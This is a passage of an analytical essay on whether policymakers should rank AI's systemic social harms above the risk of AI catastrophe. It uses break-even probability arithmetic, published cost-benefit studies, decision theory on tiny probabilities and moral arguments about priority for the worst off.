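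The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful, and Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which set up the institute's regular survey of experts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging estimates of extinction is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI, and cites Hinton's remark that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". But Harford sees some promise in forecasting smaller AI disasters, because people can observe whether those happen and may learn something about the larger ones.

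A reader's comment on the 2024 essay raised a harder problem for the ranking by asking how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. Their essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this. They hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, so doubts about the estimates count against restrictions.

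That answer is a valid objection to a licensing law, but it doesn't support a low ranking. Doubling government spending on alignment research restricts nobody, so people who want to spend more bear no heavier burden of proof than people who want to spend less. A minister who ranks misalignment near the bottom because the probabilities are unknown is assuming that they are low.

A better reply from the ranking's defenders is that they need only an upper limit on the probability of extinction. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and, trying to be humble, gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within fifty years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ignorance therefore doesn't justify an estimate of a few per cent, and people can be sure that an event is very unlikely without knowing its exact probability. But AI has no equivalent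 of the geological record, so the limit has to come from arguments such as Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a dangerously faulty system would fail in less important jobs first. The lower the limit has to be, the stronger those arguments must be.

### Deriving the break-even probability

Let S be the loss that systemic harm from AI will cause between now and 2100, and C the loss from a catastrophe, which has probability p of happening in the same period. The next unit of effort, say a billion dollars, can remove either a share r_s of the systemic loss or a share r_c of the catastrophic loss. On systemic harm it prevents r_s × S. On catastrophe it prevents p × r_c × C on average, since it achieves nothing if no catastrophe was coming. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

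p* = (r_s × S) / (r_c × C)

Systemic harm comes first only if p is below p*.

This example uses hypothetical inputs and measures both losses in life-equivalents, where one life-equivalent is a loss as bad as one death. Suppose S is 10 million, or about 135,000 a year, which is roughly three times the number of people who die on American roads each year. Suppose C is 8.2 billion, the number of people now alive. If effort is equally effective against both harms, p* is 10 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.12%. Both tournament medians for extinction are higher, so catastrophe ranks first whichever group is right.

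Suppose that effort removes ten times as large a share of systemic harm. Then p* rises to about 1.2%, and systemic harm ranks first under the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but catastrophe ranks first under the AI experts' 3%. A policymaker who trusted the two groups equally would average their medians to get 1.7%, and would put catastrophe first. Whether a tenfold advantage is realistic depends on what past policies have achieved.

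The size of S matters just as much.

| S (life-equivalents) | p* if effort is equally effective | p* if effort on systemic harm is ten times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012% | 0.12% |
| 10 million | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 100 million | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1 billion | 12% | over 100% |

In the bottom right-hand cell, systemic harm would come first even if catastrophe were certain.

S is easier to judge as a share of the value of people's lives than as a number of life-equivalents. If AI's systemic harms take away, on average, a fraction f of the value of each living person's life, then S is f × C, and p* is f × (r_s / r_c). When effort is equally effective against both, a 1% chance of extinction counts the same as making everyone's life 1% worse. The original estimate of 10 million life-equivalents corresponds to making the average life 0.12% worse, which will seem far too low to anyone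 who expects AI to entrench dictators across half the world. Someone who expects AI to make the average life 5% worse can accept the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction and still rank systemic harm first, even if it is no more tractable than extinction risk.

This is probably the best arithmetical defence of the ranking, but it requires an estimate of f, and nobody has produced a credible one. Turning a decline in trust into a fraction of a life's value would take at least as much guesswork as forecasting extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about invented numbers applies to both sides of the comparison.

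When real forecasts are used in the formula, p and C must refer to the same event. Most of the newer forecasts concern the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so C could be as low as 820 million. That makes p* ten times higher, or 1.2% and 12% when S is 10 million. The expert panel's forecast of 5% by 2100 falls between these values, and the AI models' 12.3% almost equals the upper one. Such a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, however, which would lower p* again.

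The forecasters' assumptions about precautions also matter. Another reader of the 2024 essay observed that a large asteroid might have almost no chance of destroying humanity only because people would deflect it, which would be a terrible reason to cancel the deflection mission. The p in the formula is the risk that remains after everything people are already going to do. A low forecast that depends on heavy spending on safety can't justify withdrawing that spending.

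### Counting people who are not yet born

So far C has included only people alive today. A newborn has a whole life ahead, so each member of a future generation can be given twice the value of an average living person. Adding one such generation, the same size as the present one, triples C. With S at 10 million, p* then falls to 0.04% if effort is equally effective, and to 0.41%, barely above the superforecasters' median, if it is ten times as effective on systemic harm. With a hundred future generations, each given the same weight as the present one, p* falls to roughly 0.001% and 0.01%, far below both medians.

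If C includes trillions of possible descendants, almost any probability above zero is enough to rank catastrophe first, though decision theorists disagree about whether to rely on expected value when probabilities are that small. Someone who gives future generations great weight still need not rank catastrophe first, because social damage can also last. If an AI-supported dictatorship would make life worse for as many generations as extinction would prevent, S grows in proportion to C and p* does not change.

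### What cost-benefit studies recommend

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why even a small chance of helping can seem worth taking. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, about four-fifths of the hypothetical systemic loss of 10 million. However, it is hard to know whether they can lower the probability by that much.

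In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley do a fuller calculation for the United States government, using a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost under $400 billion over ten years. They judge that the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would lower an average American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving at least 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million.

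American agencies value such savings by asking how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Even at the Department of Transportation's lowest value, $7 million a life, the package would be worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefits are still worth $646 billion, about four-fifths of which goes to Americans already alive. On these figures, the package would pay for itself if it cut the risk by only 0.062 percentage points.

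The calculation deliberately leaves out distant generations, so a critic who rejects longtermism, as Gebru and her co-authors do, has no moral reason to dismiss it. It leaves them out because a government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

Shulman and Thornley's analysis is much weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion package would go to pandemic defences, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They argue that preventing outbreaks as bad as Covid-19, which have come about once a century, would alone justify the pandemic spending, so somebody who thinks AI is a normal technology could support nearly the whole package. The 0.1-point reduction is their own judgement about the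 package as a whole, and they give no separate estimate for AI.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, considers AI alone. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. If a life is worth $10 million, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Counting one future generation raises this to 29.5%. Jones also varied the assumptions at random over ten million runs, with the initial risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

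Those zeros matter for the ranking. With everything else at the baseline, Jones recommends spending nothing at an initial risk of 0.1%, because the first dollar would do more good as ordinary consumption. Solving the model's equation puts the threshold for any spending at a risk of about 0.24% over the decade. The tournament's medians cover 78 years. If the risk is spread evenly, the AI experts' 3% comes to 0.39% a decade and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to 0.05%. Optimal spending in Jones's model would then be about 5.5% of GDP a year on the experts' figure, one of the largest items of public spending, and zero on the superforecasters'. The difference comes from a disagreement that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as noise.

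Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar threshold for a different decision. In their baseline, AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year would be worth developing only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. They also find that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the low risk that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts. But that figure assumes the sacrifice would eliminate the risk entirely, which no available measure can guarantee.

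None of these studies compares spending on catastrophe prevention with spending on inequality, concentrated power or lost trust. They test whether preventing catastrophe is worth its cost, and a programme to help young workers might pass the same test. The results are a good reason to think that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophe, at least if the risk is not far below 1%, but a rich country could also be spending too little on social harms.

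### A low bar for attention

Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate that a huge loss can matter even when its probability is low. The shuttle exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk nearer one in 100. For a technology that could kill everyone, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is about one serious accident in ten million flights.

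At a probability of one in ten million, though, the expected death toll from extinction would be 820. The break-even probability in the first example, 0.12%, is about 12,000 times higher. A risk can therefore be far too large to ignore and still rank below a social harm. Price's argument is strong against editors and officials who want to stop discussing extinction, but weak against people who acknowledge the risk and put other work first.

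Price rejects the charge that such reasoning would let any far-fetched doom scenario halt any project, arguing that the probabilities people actually claim for AI are far from tiny. This relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthless, so it won't persuade them. He also argues, more persuasively, that doing nothing is itself a choice when a decision can't wait, and that risk managers have always had to work with rough and disputed expert judgements.

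### Decision rules that avoid a single probability

A range of probabilities is one honest way to express a rough judgement. If every value in the range is below the break-even point p*, systemic harm ranks first, and if every value is above it, catastrophe does. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, so with a break-even point of 1.2%, the range supports neither ranking. Planning for the highest probability in the range would put catastrophe first and planning for the lowest would put systemic harm first, so the choice of rule would determine the ranking. The range is more useful for judging a particular policy, because a policy whose benefits exceed its costs at both 0.25% and 12% is safe to adopt.

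Minimax regret is a decision rule that uses no probabilities. Regret is the gap between what a decision achieves and what the best decision would have achieved, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that the next billion dollars would save 100,000 life-equivalents if a funder spent it on systemic harm. If the funder spent it on catastrophe instead, it would save 8.2 million on average if a catastrophe were otherwise coming, and none if not. (These numbers also give a break-even point of 1.2%.) The largest possible regret is 8.1 million for spending on systemic harm and 100,000 for spending on catastrophe, so the rule favours spending on catastrophe.

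Minimax regret doesn't help the ranking's defenders. With only these two outcomes, it gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation that puts catastrophe at 50%, which is higher than almost any forecaster's estimate. If the funder could divide the money and its effects stayed proportional, the rule would allocate 98.8% of it to preventing catastrophe. The answer also depends on which outcomes the analyst lists. If the analyst added one in which an attempt to prevent catastrophe causes it, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear nonproliferation might, funding prevention could have the largest regret.

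Narayanan and Kapoor propose looking for policies that people with different worldviews can accept. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they ask policymakers to prefer measures that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They recommend three groups of "no regret" policies. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill through transparency rules, technical expertise in government and research on risks. The third consists of direct precautions that help however AI develops, including early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

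This is sensible advice, and people who fear extinction could accept nearly all of it. But the advice sorts policies by how widely people can support them, and a widely supported policy may address either kind of harm. A legislature that can fund either local newspapers or an early-warning system for dangerous AI, both no-regret measures, still has to decide which danger matters more. The principle that a state shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs doesn't settle that choice either, because both measures only involve spending money.

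Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a fourth group of policies, such as promoting competition by releasing open models. They say these would help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously for now and being ready to change course. That makes sense only if an uncontrollable system is unlikely to arrive before governments can reverse the policy. Nobody can recall a model once its files are public, so to recommend such releases, they must believe the probability of catastrophe is low enough to justify the risk, even if they decline to put a number on it.

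## Decision theory on tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Anyone who counts enough future lives can rank extinction first, however unlikely it is. A defender of ranking social harms first might answer that sensible people ignore remote possibilities, whatever is at stake. If that answer works, the defender may not need to forecast catastrophe.

### Pascal's mugging

In "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a stranger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days of happy life in return. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is honest, he gains 1,000 happy days on average by accepting, which is probably worth more than his wallet. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the stranger can promise more days to compensate. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the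 story.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, explains why it would be a mistake for Pascal to escape by giving the promise a probability of exactly zero. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, no evidence can raise a probability from zero, so Pascal would have to keep disbelieving even if the stranger showed him the magic at work.

Fanaticism is the view that for any probability p above zero and any finite value u, there is some value U so large that a chance p of U is better than u for certain. It implies that Pascal should pay the mugger in Pascal's mugging if the promised reward is large enough. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because p × U exceeds u whenever U is larger than u/p.

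Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can either spend $2,000 on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. The research has the higher expected value, although a donor who funds it will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing.

The same arithmetic appears in arguments about extinction that count the people who might one day live. global dis:connect, a research centre in Munich, quotes Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. A reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰ can be worth 10²⁰ lives only if about 10⁴⁰ lives are at stake. If systemic harm amounts to 10 million life-equivalents, as in the earlier example, a threat to 10⁴⁰ lives outranks it at any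 probability above 1 in 10³³.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if extinction is unfathomably bad because it rules out every future life, then preventing it should be everyone's top priority all the time. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God.

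### Thresholds, limits and caution

The oldest way to keep tiny probabilities of enormous losses from dominating a decision is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Philosophers call this probability discounting, and they have suggested very different thresholds.

| Proposer | Ignore probabilities below | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man has this chance of dying on a given day, and reasonable people ignore it |
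| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | This is the gap between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which keeps nobody awake |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | This is roughly the chance of 50 tails in a row, which Monton treats as zero |

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who always maximise expected utility may well end up "poor and on death's door". The usual defence of expected value is that results average out over many gambles, but a person lives only once and will not face enough long shots for one to pay off. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and countless people make decisions in it, so results can average out across their choices. This reply is fair for charitable gifts but less so for human extinction, which can happen only once.

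Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds look too high for everyday life. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who put the risk of death at about one in a million for every 35 miles of cycling or 500 miles of driving. People don't generally consider it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt to guard against risks this small.

Another option is to put a limit on utility, the measure of how much an outcome counts. Each further death then adds less to the loss, and the total never passes a ceiling. But the ceiling would have to be very low to protect the ranking. A systemic harm of 10 million life-equivalents would match a 1% risk of extinction only if the ceiling were one billion, assuming effort is equally effective against both. The deaths of all 8.2 billion people now alive would then count as no more than one billion life-equivalents.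 Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of limits on losses, since each further year of suffering seems no less bad than the last.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's approach, the third, changes the weight that probabilities receive. A cautious person might square the chance of a gain, so that one in a million counts as one in a trillion. Pascal's mugger can get around this by making his promise a million times larger. For losses, the same caution makes the ranking harder to defend. The cautious person squares the chance of escaping the disaster, and (1 − p)² is about 1 − 2p when p is small, so a one-in-a-million risk counts as nearly two in a million. This method reduces the weight of a catastrophe only for someone who likes taking risks.

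### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unwelcome feature. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, a hundred years with a probability of 0.998. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and dies that night.

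Beckstead and Thomas call someone reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, if they accept every swap and agree that the last ticket is better than the first. Someone who refuses a swap is timid, because they think that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a minute fall in its probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which makes the comparisons inconsistent.

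The chain works for losses too. A 99.9% chance of 10,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 deaths for certain, a 99.8% chance of 100,000 is worse still, and so on. After seven such steps, the toll exceeds the number of people now alive, while the probability is still above 99%. With steps this large, the chain can reach tiny probabilities only by including people not yet born. The paradox is therefore a much bigger problem for people who count a vast future population than for those who count only the living.

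Timidity looks strangest near a threshold. Buffon's rule, which ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, implies that a government should remove a 1-in-9,999 chance of a single death before a 1-in-10,001 chance of human extinction. Bounded utility has the odd implication that the importance of helping people today depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling on value, and so on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson points out that a donor might therefore need to study Egyptology to choose between two charities.

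Wilkinson also poses a dilemma for anyone who would save one life for certain rather than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives. If they would not also choose a much smaller certain benefit, such as curing one headache, over that chance, then multiplying all the payoffs by the same large number reverses their choice, even though the probabilities and the relative sizes of the payoffs stay the same. If they would choose the headache cure, then there are two almost equal probabilities, somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, such that curing a headache at the higher probability is at least as good as saving any number of lives at the lower one. The first half of the dilemma assumes that enough headaches add up to a life, which some moral theories deny.

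Many people will still find fanaticism harder to believe than any of this. Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions are reliable, and cites experiments in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Intuitions that dismiss a 1% risk are a poor guide to AI, since many forecasts put the chance of catastrophe at about 1%.

Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas consider a ticket with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so whatever its owner wins, they would rather have a new ticket. Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can set the theory aside when it leads to absurd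 results like these, just as they managed without it for most of history. That would let Pascal refuse to pay the mugger, but a government would still need some way to decide which dangers are too unlikely to matter.

### Splitting one disaster into many

Discounting also depends on how finely someone describes a disaster. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the next hundred years, ten times Buffon's threshold. The chance that it does so on one particular day is about 1 in 37 million, below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Specifying the second and which of 1,000 data centres the disaster starts in lowers the chance of each version to about 1 in 3 quadrillion, below even Monton's threshold. Someone who ignored every such version would ignore the whole risk. Kosonen, who makes the point with asteroid strikes at particular hours, calls this the outcome individuation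 problem.

A driver who made the same mistake, judging each trip separately, would never wear a seatbelt. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill use, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on the road, but the chance on any one 20-mile trip is 1 in 25 million. Inequality can also grow in countless slightly different ways, so it would be unfair to divide catastrophe into separate scenarios while treating systemic harm as a single outcome.

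Beckstead and Thomas offer a fix called tail discounting, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end. Splitting an outcome into less probable versions no longer gets it ignored, because the total probability of something at least that bad stays the same. But Kosonen notes that even a very improbable extinction can count under this rule. If there is a reasonable chance of a worse future, such as one full of suffering, extinction isn't at the extreme end. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction may ignore it if its total probability is below the threshold.

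Even the repaired rule doesn't fully avoid fanaticism. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it ranks a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a prize above any certain good, if the prize is big enough. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of discounting either has this problem or leads to cyclic preferences.

### How the thresholds compare with AI forecasts

Most forecasts of AI catastrophe are far above all three thresholds. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that an optimist's estimate would be around 1 in 6,700, still above Buffon's threshold.

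Anyone who wants to discount AI catastrophe must therefore first show that these forecasts are much too high. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges one of the main arguments for them, that AI systems will seize power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad observes that money is useful for most goals too, but most people don't rob banks. Thorstad thinks such doubts affect the relative priority of immediate and distant harms from AI. They do so only by lowering the probability of catastrophe, and a weakness in one argument doesn't bring that probability below 1 in 10,000.

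If someone did show that the probability was that low, discounting would often be unnecessary. When only living people count and effort is equally effective against both harms, the break-even probability in the earlier example is 0.12%, twelve times Buffon's threshold, so ordinary expected value reasoning would already rank systemic harm first. Discounting changes the result only for people who count many future generations and also think catastrophe extremely unlikely, so critics who reject longtermism have little use for it.

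Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their objection to astronomical stakes doesn't settle the matter. They write that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic policies, including far more spending and perhaps a halt to AI development. They reject those policies because they think the 1% estimate has no sound basis.

### One donor's tiny chance of making a difference

Even if catastrophe is fairly likely, one person has almost no chance of preventing it. Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000, who could save about 2.5 lives by giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation. Kosonen assumes a 1 in 1,000 risk of AI catastrophe over the next century and that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk. The donor's $10,000 would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore so small a chance, but Monton would not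 ignore it because his threshold is 200,000 times lower than that.

Expected value alone doesn't clearly favour AI safety here. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 8.2 billion people saves 0.8 lives on average, so spending the money on bednets, which would save about 2.5, is better unless more than 25 billion lives are at stake. But if the risk were 3%, the AI experts' median, and the money removed the same share of it, the gift would save about 25 living people on average, ten times as many as bednets.

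Ignoring small chances of making a difference can also lead people to choose the plainly worse of two plans. In one of Kosonen's examples, humanity has a billion years left on Earth, and the decision-maker ignores any chance below a threshold just above 2%. One space programme has a 3% chance of extending humanity's future to two billion years and a 2% chance of extending it to five billion. A second programme is the same, except that half of the five-billion-year cases become two-billion-year cases, which leaves a 4% chance of two billion years and a 1% chance of five billion. Someone who ignores the chance of five billion years in both programmes will pick the second, because it has the higher chance of two billion.

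The more serious problem arises when everyone follows the rule. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If a million systems each had an independent 1 in 200,000 chance, firing them all would stop the asteroid more than 99% of the time. But if every operator uses Condorcet's threshold and firing has a small downside, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

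Kosonen proposes applying the threshold to what everyone can achieve together. The donor would then consider whether all the people working on AI safety together have a reasonable chance of preventing catastrophe. This is the best answer to the problem, but it leaves open who belongs to the group, and it matters whether their chances are independent. A million people who pay the same mugger are no more likely to get their happy days than one person is, because the outcome for all of them depends on whether he is honest. AI safety might be partly like that, since all the researchers will fail if no method of control can work.

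Governments hardly need this solution, because they can lower the probability of catastrophe by more on their own. By Kosonen's figures, $1 billion would lower it by 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. Shulman and Thornley's package against several kinds of catastrophe would lower it by at least 1 in 1,000.

A rule against long shots also disfavours much of the work on AI's social harms. Bednets do well in Kosonen's comparison because their effect is treated as certain. A donor who pays for a campaign against democratic backsliding will most likely change nothing, so the rule would favour retraining a few junior programmers over trying to save a free press.

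Opposition to fanaticism is a good reply to anyone who would put extinction first at any probability because 10⁴⁰ lives might depend on it, but not to someone who thinks the probability is 1% and cares only about people now alive. Anyone using it to defend the ranking needs evidence that the probability of extinction, or everyone's combined chance of reducing it, is below a threshold they can justify, though they don't need an exact forecast.

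## Moral arguments for giving priority to the worst off

Gebru, Bender and other critics of extinction-focused AI safety talk less about probabilities than about the people AI is already hurting. They combine three arguments: that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is badly off, that people whom an institution has wronged have a claim to redress, and that a narrow group has decided which risks deserve attention. Someone can accept any of these without the others, and each affects the ranking differently.

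### Extra weight for badly off people

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known statement in the 1990s, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed it into a method for judging government policy. Prioritarians don't value equality for its own sake. Anyone who does must accept that extinction would improve the world in one respect, by ending inequality.

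Suppose that moral value is the square root of a person's wellbeing, w. Raising someone from level 4 to level 5 then adds 0.24 units (√5 − √4), and raising someone from 36 to 37 adds 0.08. For smaller and smaller changes, the ratio of the first gain to the second approaches three, because the slope of √w is 1/(2√w), which is 1/4 at level 4 and 1/12 at level 36.

If AI's systemic harms fell only on people at level 4, and a catastrophe killed only people at level 36, this weighting would raise the break-even probability at most threefold. In the earlier example, where systemic harm amounts to 10 million life-equivalents, the break-even probability would rise from 0.12% to 0.37% if effort is equally effective against both harms. That is just below the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction, so catastrophe would still rank first. If effort is ten times as effective against systemic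 harm, the break-even probability would rise from 1.2% to 3.7%, and the AI experts' 3% would no longer put catastrophe first.

In practice the increase would be smaller, because extinction kills the worst off too. Death also takes everything from its victims, so it counts for more per unit of wellbeing than a small loss does. Someone who falls from level 36 to zero loses 6 units of moral value, or 1/6 for each unit of wellbeing, which is twice the weight of a small loss at level 36. This difference matters if the extra weight applies to how people's lives actually turn out, as some prioritarians believe. Others apply it to people's prospects, so they count a slightly lower risk of death as a small gain to someone who expects a good life.

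| Who would die | Rise in break-even probability, weighting prospects | Rise, weighting outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is at level 36 | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Half are at level 4, half at level 36 | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |

The weighting can also lower the priority of systemic harm. The best causal evidence of harm concerns junior programmers at large firms, who are not among the world's worst off. In the half-and-half world, if all systemic harm fell on people at level 36, weighting outcomes would reduce the break-even probability to about 0.4 times its unweighted value.

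A steeper formula doesn't fix the argument. If a logarithm replaces the square root, a small loss at level 4 counts nine times as much as one at level 36, but a fall to zero becomes infinitely bad. A prioritarian who weighted outcomes would then have to put preventing deaths above everything else. Prioritarianism therefore supports the ranking only modestly at best, and the ranking still requires an estimate of how likely catastrophe is.

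### Complaints that nobody can add together

Contractualists, who ask what each affected person could reasonably reject, go further and refuse to add up different people's losses. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, contractualism's main proponent, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuer must help Jones however many millions are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

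Johann Frick extended this reasoning to risk in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015). On Frick's account, a person's complaint depends on what they could expect to lose before the outcome is known. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* explains how this account can justify mass vaccination. A vaccine may be almost certain to kill a few of the millions who receive it, but each of them has good reason to accept it beforehand.

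On the same account, individuals have only very weak complaints about a small risk of catastrophe. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average. But the account implies that Arthur must treat the patients, because each of them stands to gain a whole life, while the research would give each citizen only a one-in-two-million chance of being saved.

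Some contractualists instead consider the complaints of the people who would actually die. That would strengthen the case for the research if each citizen's risk were independent, because Arthur could then expect to save about 50 people. In an AI catastrophe, though, either everyone dies or nobody does. Curran points out that Arthur is almost certain to save no one, so he can't tell the patients that others would have died in their place.

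A more moderate view allows adding up smaller harms to different people when each is close enough to the larger harm. For example, it might be right to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death. Curran replies that a tiny risk of death isn't close enough to death. If Harry sees a child choking across a road, it would be wrong for him to refuse to help because a car might hit him. The reply is less convincing for large groups, since it concerns what one person must risk for a child, not whether 100 million people must stay at risk for the sake of ten.

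On the strict view, preventing catastrophe comes first only if:

d × L > b

where d is the fall in each person's probability of dying, L is what a person loses by dying, and b is the largest loss that work on systemic harm would spare any one person. The size of the population appears nowhere. Prioritarians move the break-even probability, but contractualists of this kind replace it with a different test.

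Counting only living people does not affect that test, and systemic harm can easily pass it. Shulman and Thornley expect their package to cut risk by 0.055 percentage points, which is worth about eight days of life to someone with forty years left. Most people would say that a parent whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered to repay tens of thousands of euros lost more than that.

A small donor can use this argument to rank the harms without estimating the chance of catastrophe. On Kosonen's figures, $10,000 removes one ten-millionth of the risk. Even if catastrophe were certain, the donation would give each person with forty years left only about two more minutes of life on average. A government spending $100 billion can't ignore the probability, because it might remove a large share of the risk. The small donor's ranking depends on judging each donation alone, as in the asteroid case,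 where nobody fires the defences because each has so little chance of success.

The argument also supports giving priority to only some of the harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. Wrongful accusations and lost jobs give particular people strong complaints. But the argument gives campaigns for democracy or a trusted press as little support as a rule against long shots does, because each beneficiary's complaint is about as weak as that of any one of Arthur's 100 million citizens.

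The argument also does not support ranking AI's social harms above problems unrelated to AI. Rethink Priorities concludes that contractualists should usually favour charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. It concedes that they should favour AI safety if extinction were likely enough and the work made a large enough difference. It also concedes that buying bednets usually reduces the risk to many people by a modest amount, so the contrast with catastrophe prevention is less sharp than in Arthur's case.

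### Redress for people already wronged

A complaint of injustice depends on who caused the harm as well as how bad it is. The Dutch parents could point to the officials who accused them and the rule those officials applied. Nobody has yet suffered in an AI catastrophe, so nobody can ask for compensation. A defender of the ranking could argue that a state should repair the harm it has caused before it protects people from possible future harm.

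Rethink Priorities tests this kind of priority with an example. Bill has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window. He can either repair the window or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonizing death. Ann's claim is valid, but Bill should save Carl. Greater needs can therefore outweigh claims of justice, and choosing between them requires comparing their strength.

Justice also assigns duties to particular wrongdoers. The tax authority owed its victims compensation regardless of what a research council spent on AI safety, and the council could not have met that obligation by cutting the research. If AI developers expose eight billion people to a serious risk of death without their consent, those people also have a complaint against identifiable companies. This argument from justice therefore supports action against both social and catastrophic harms, even if only living people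 count.

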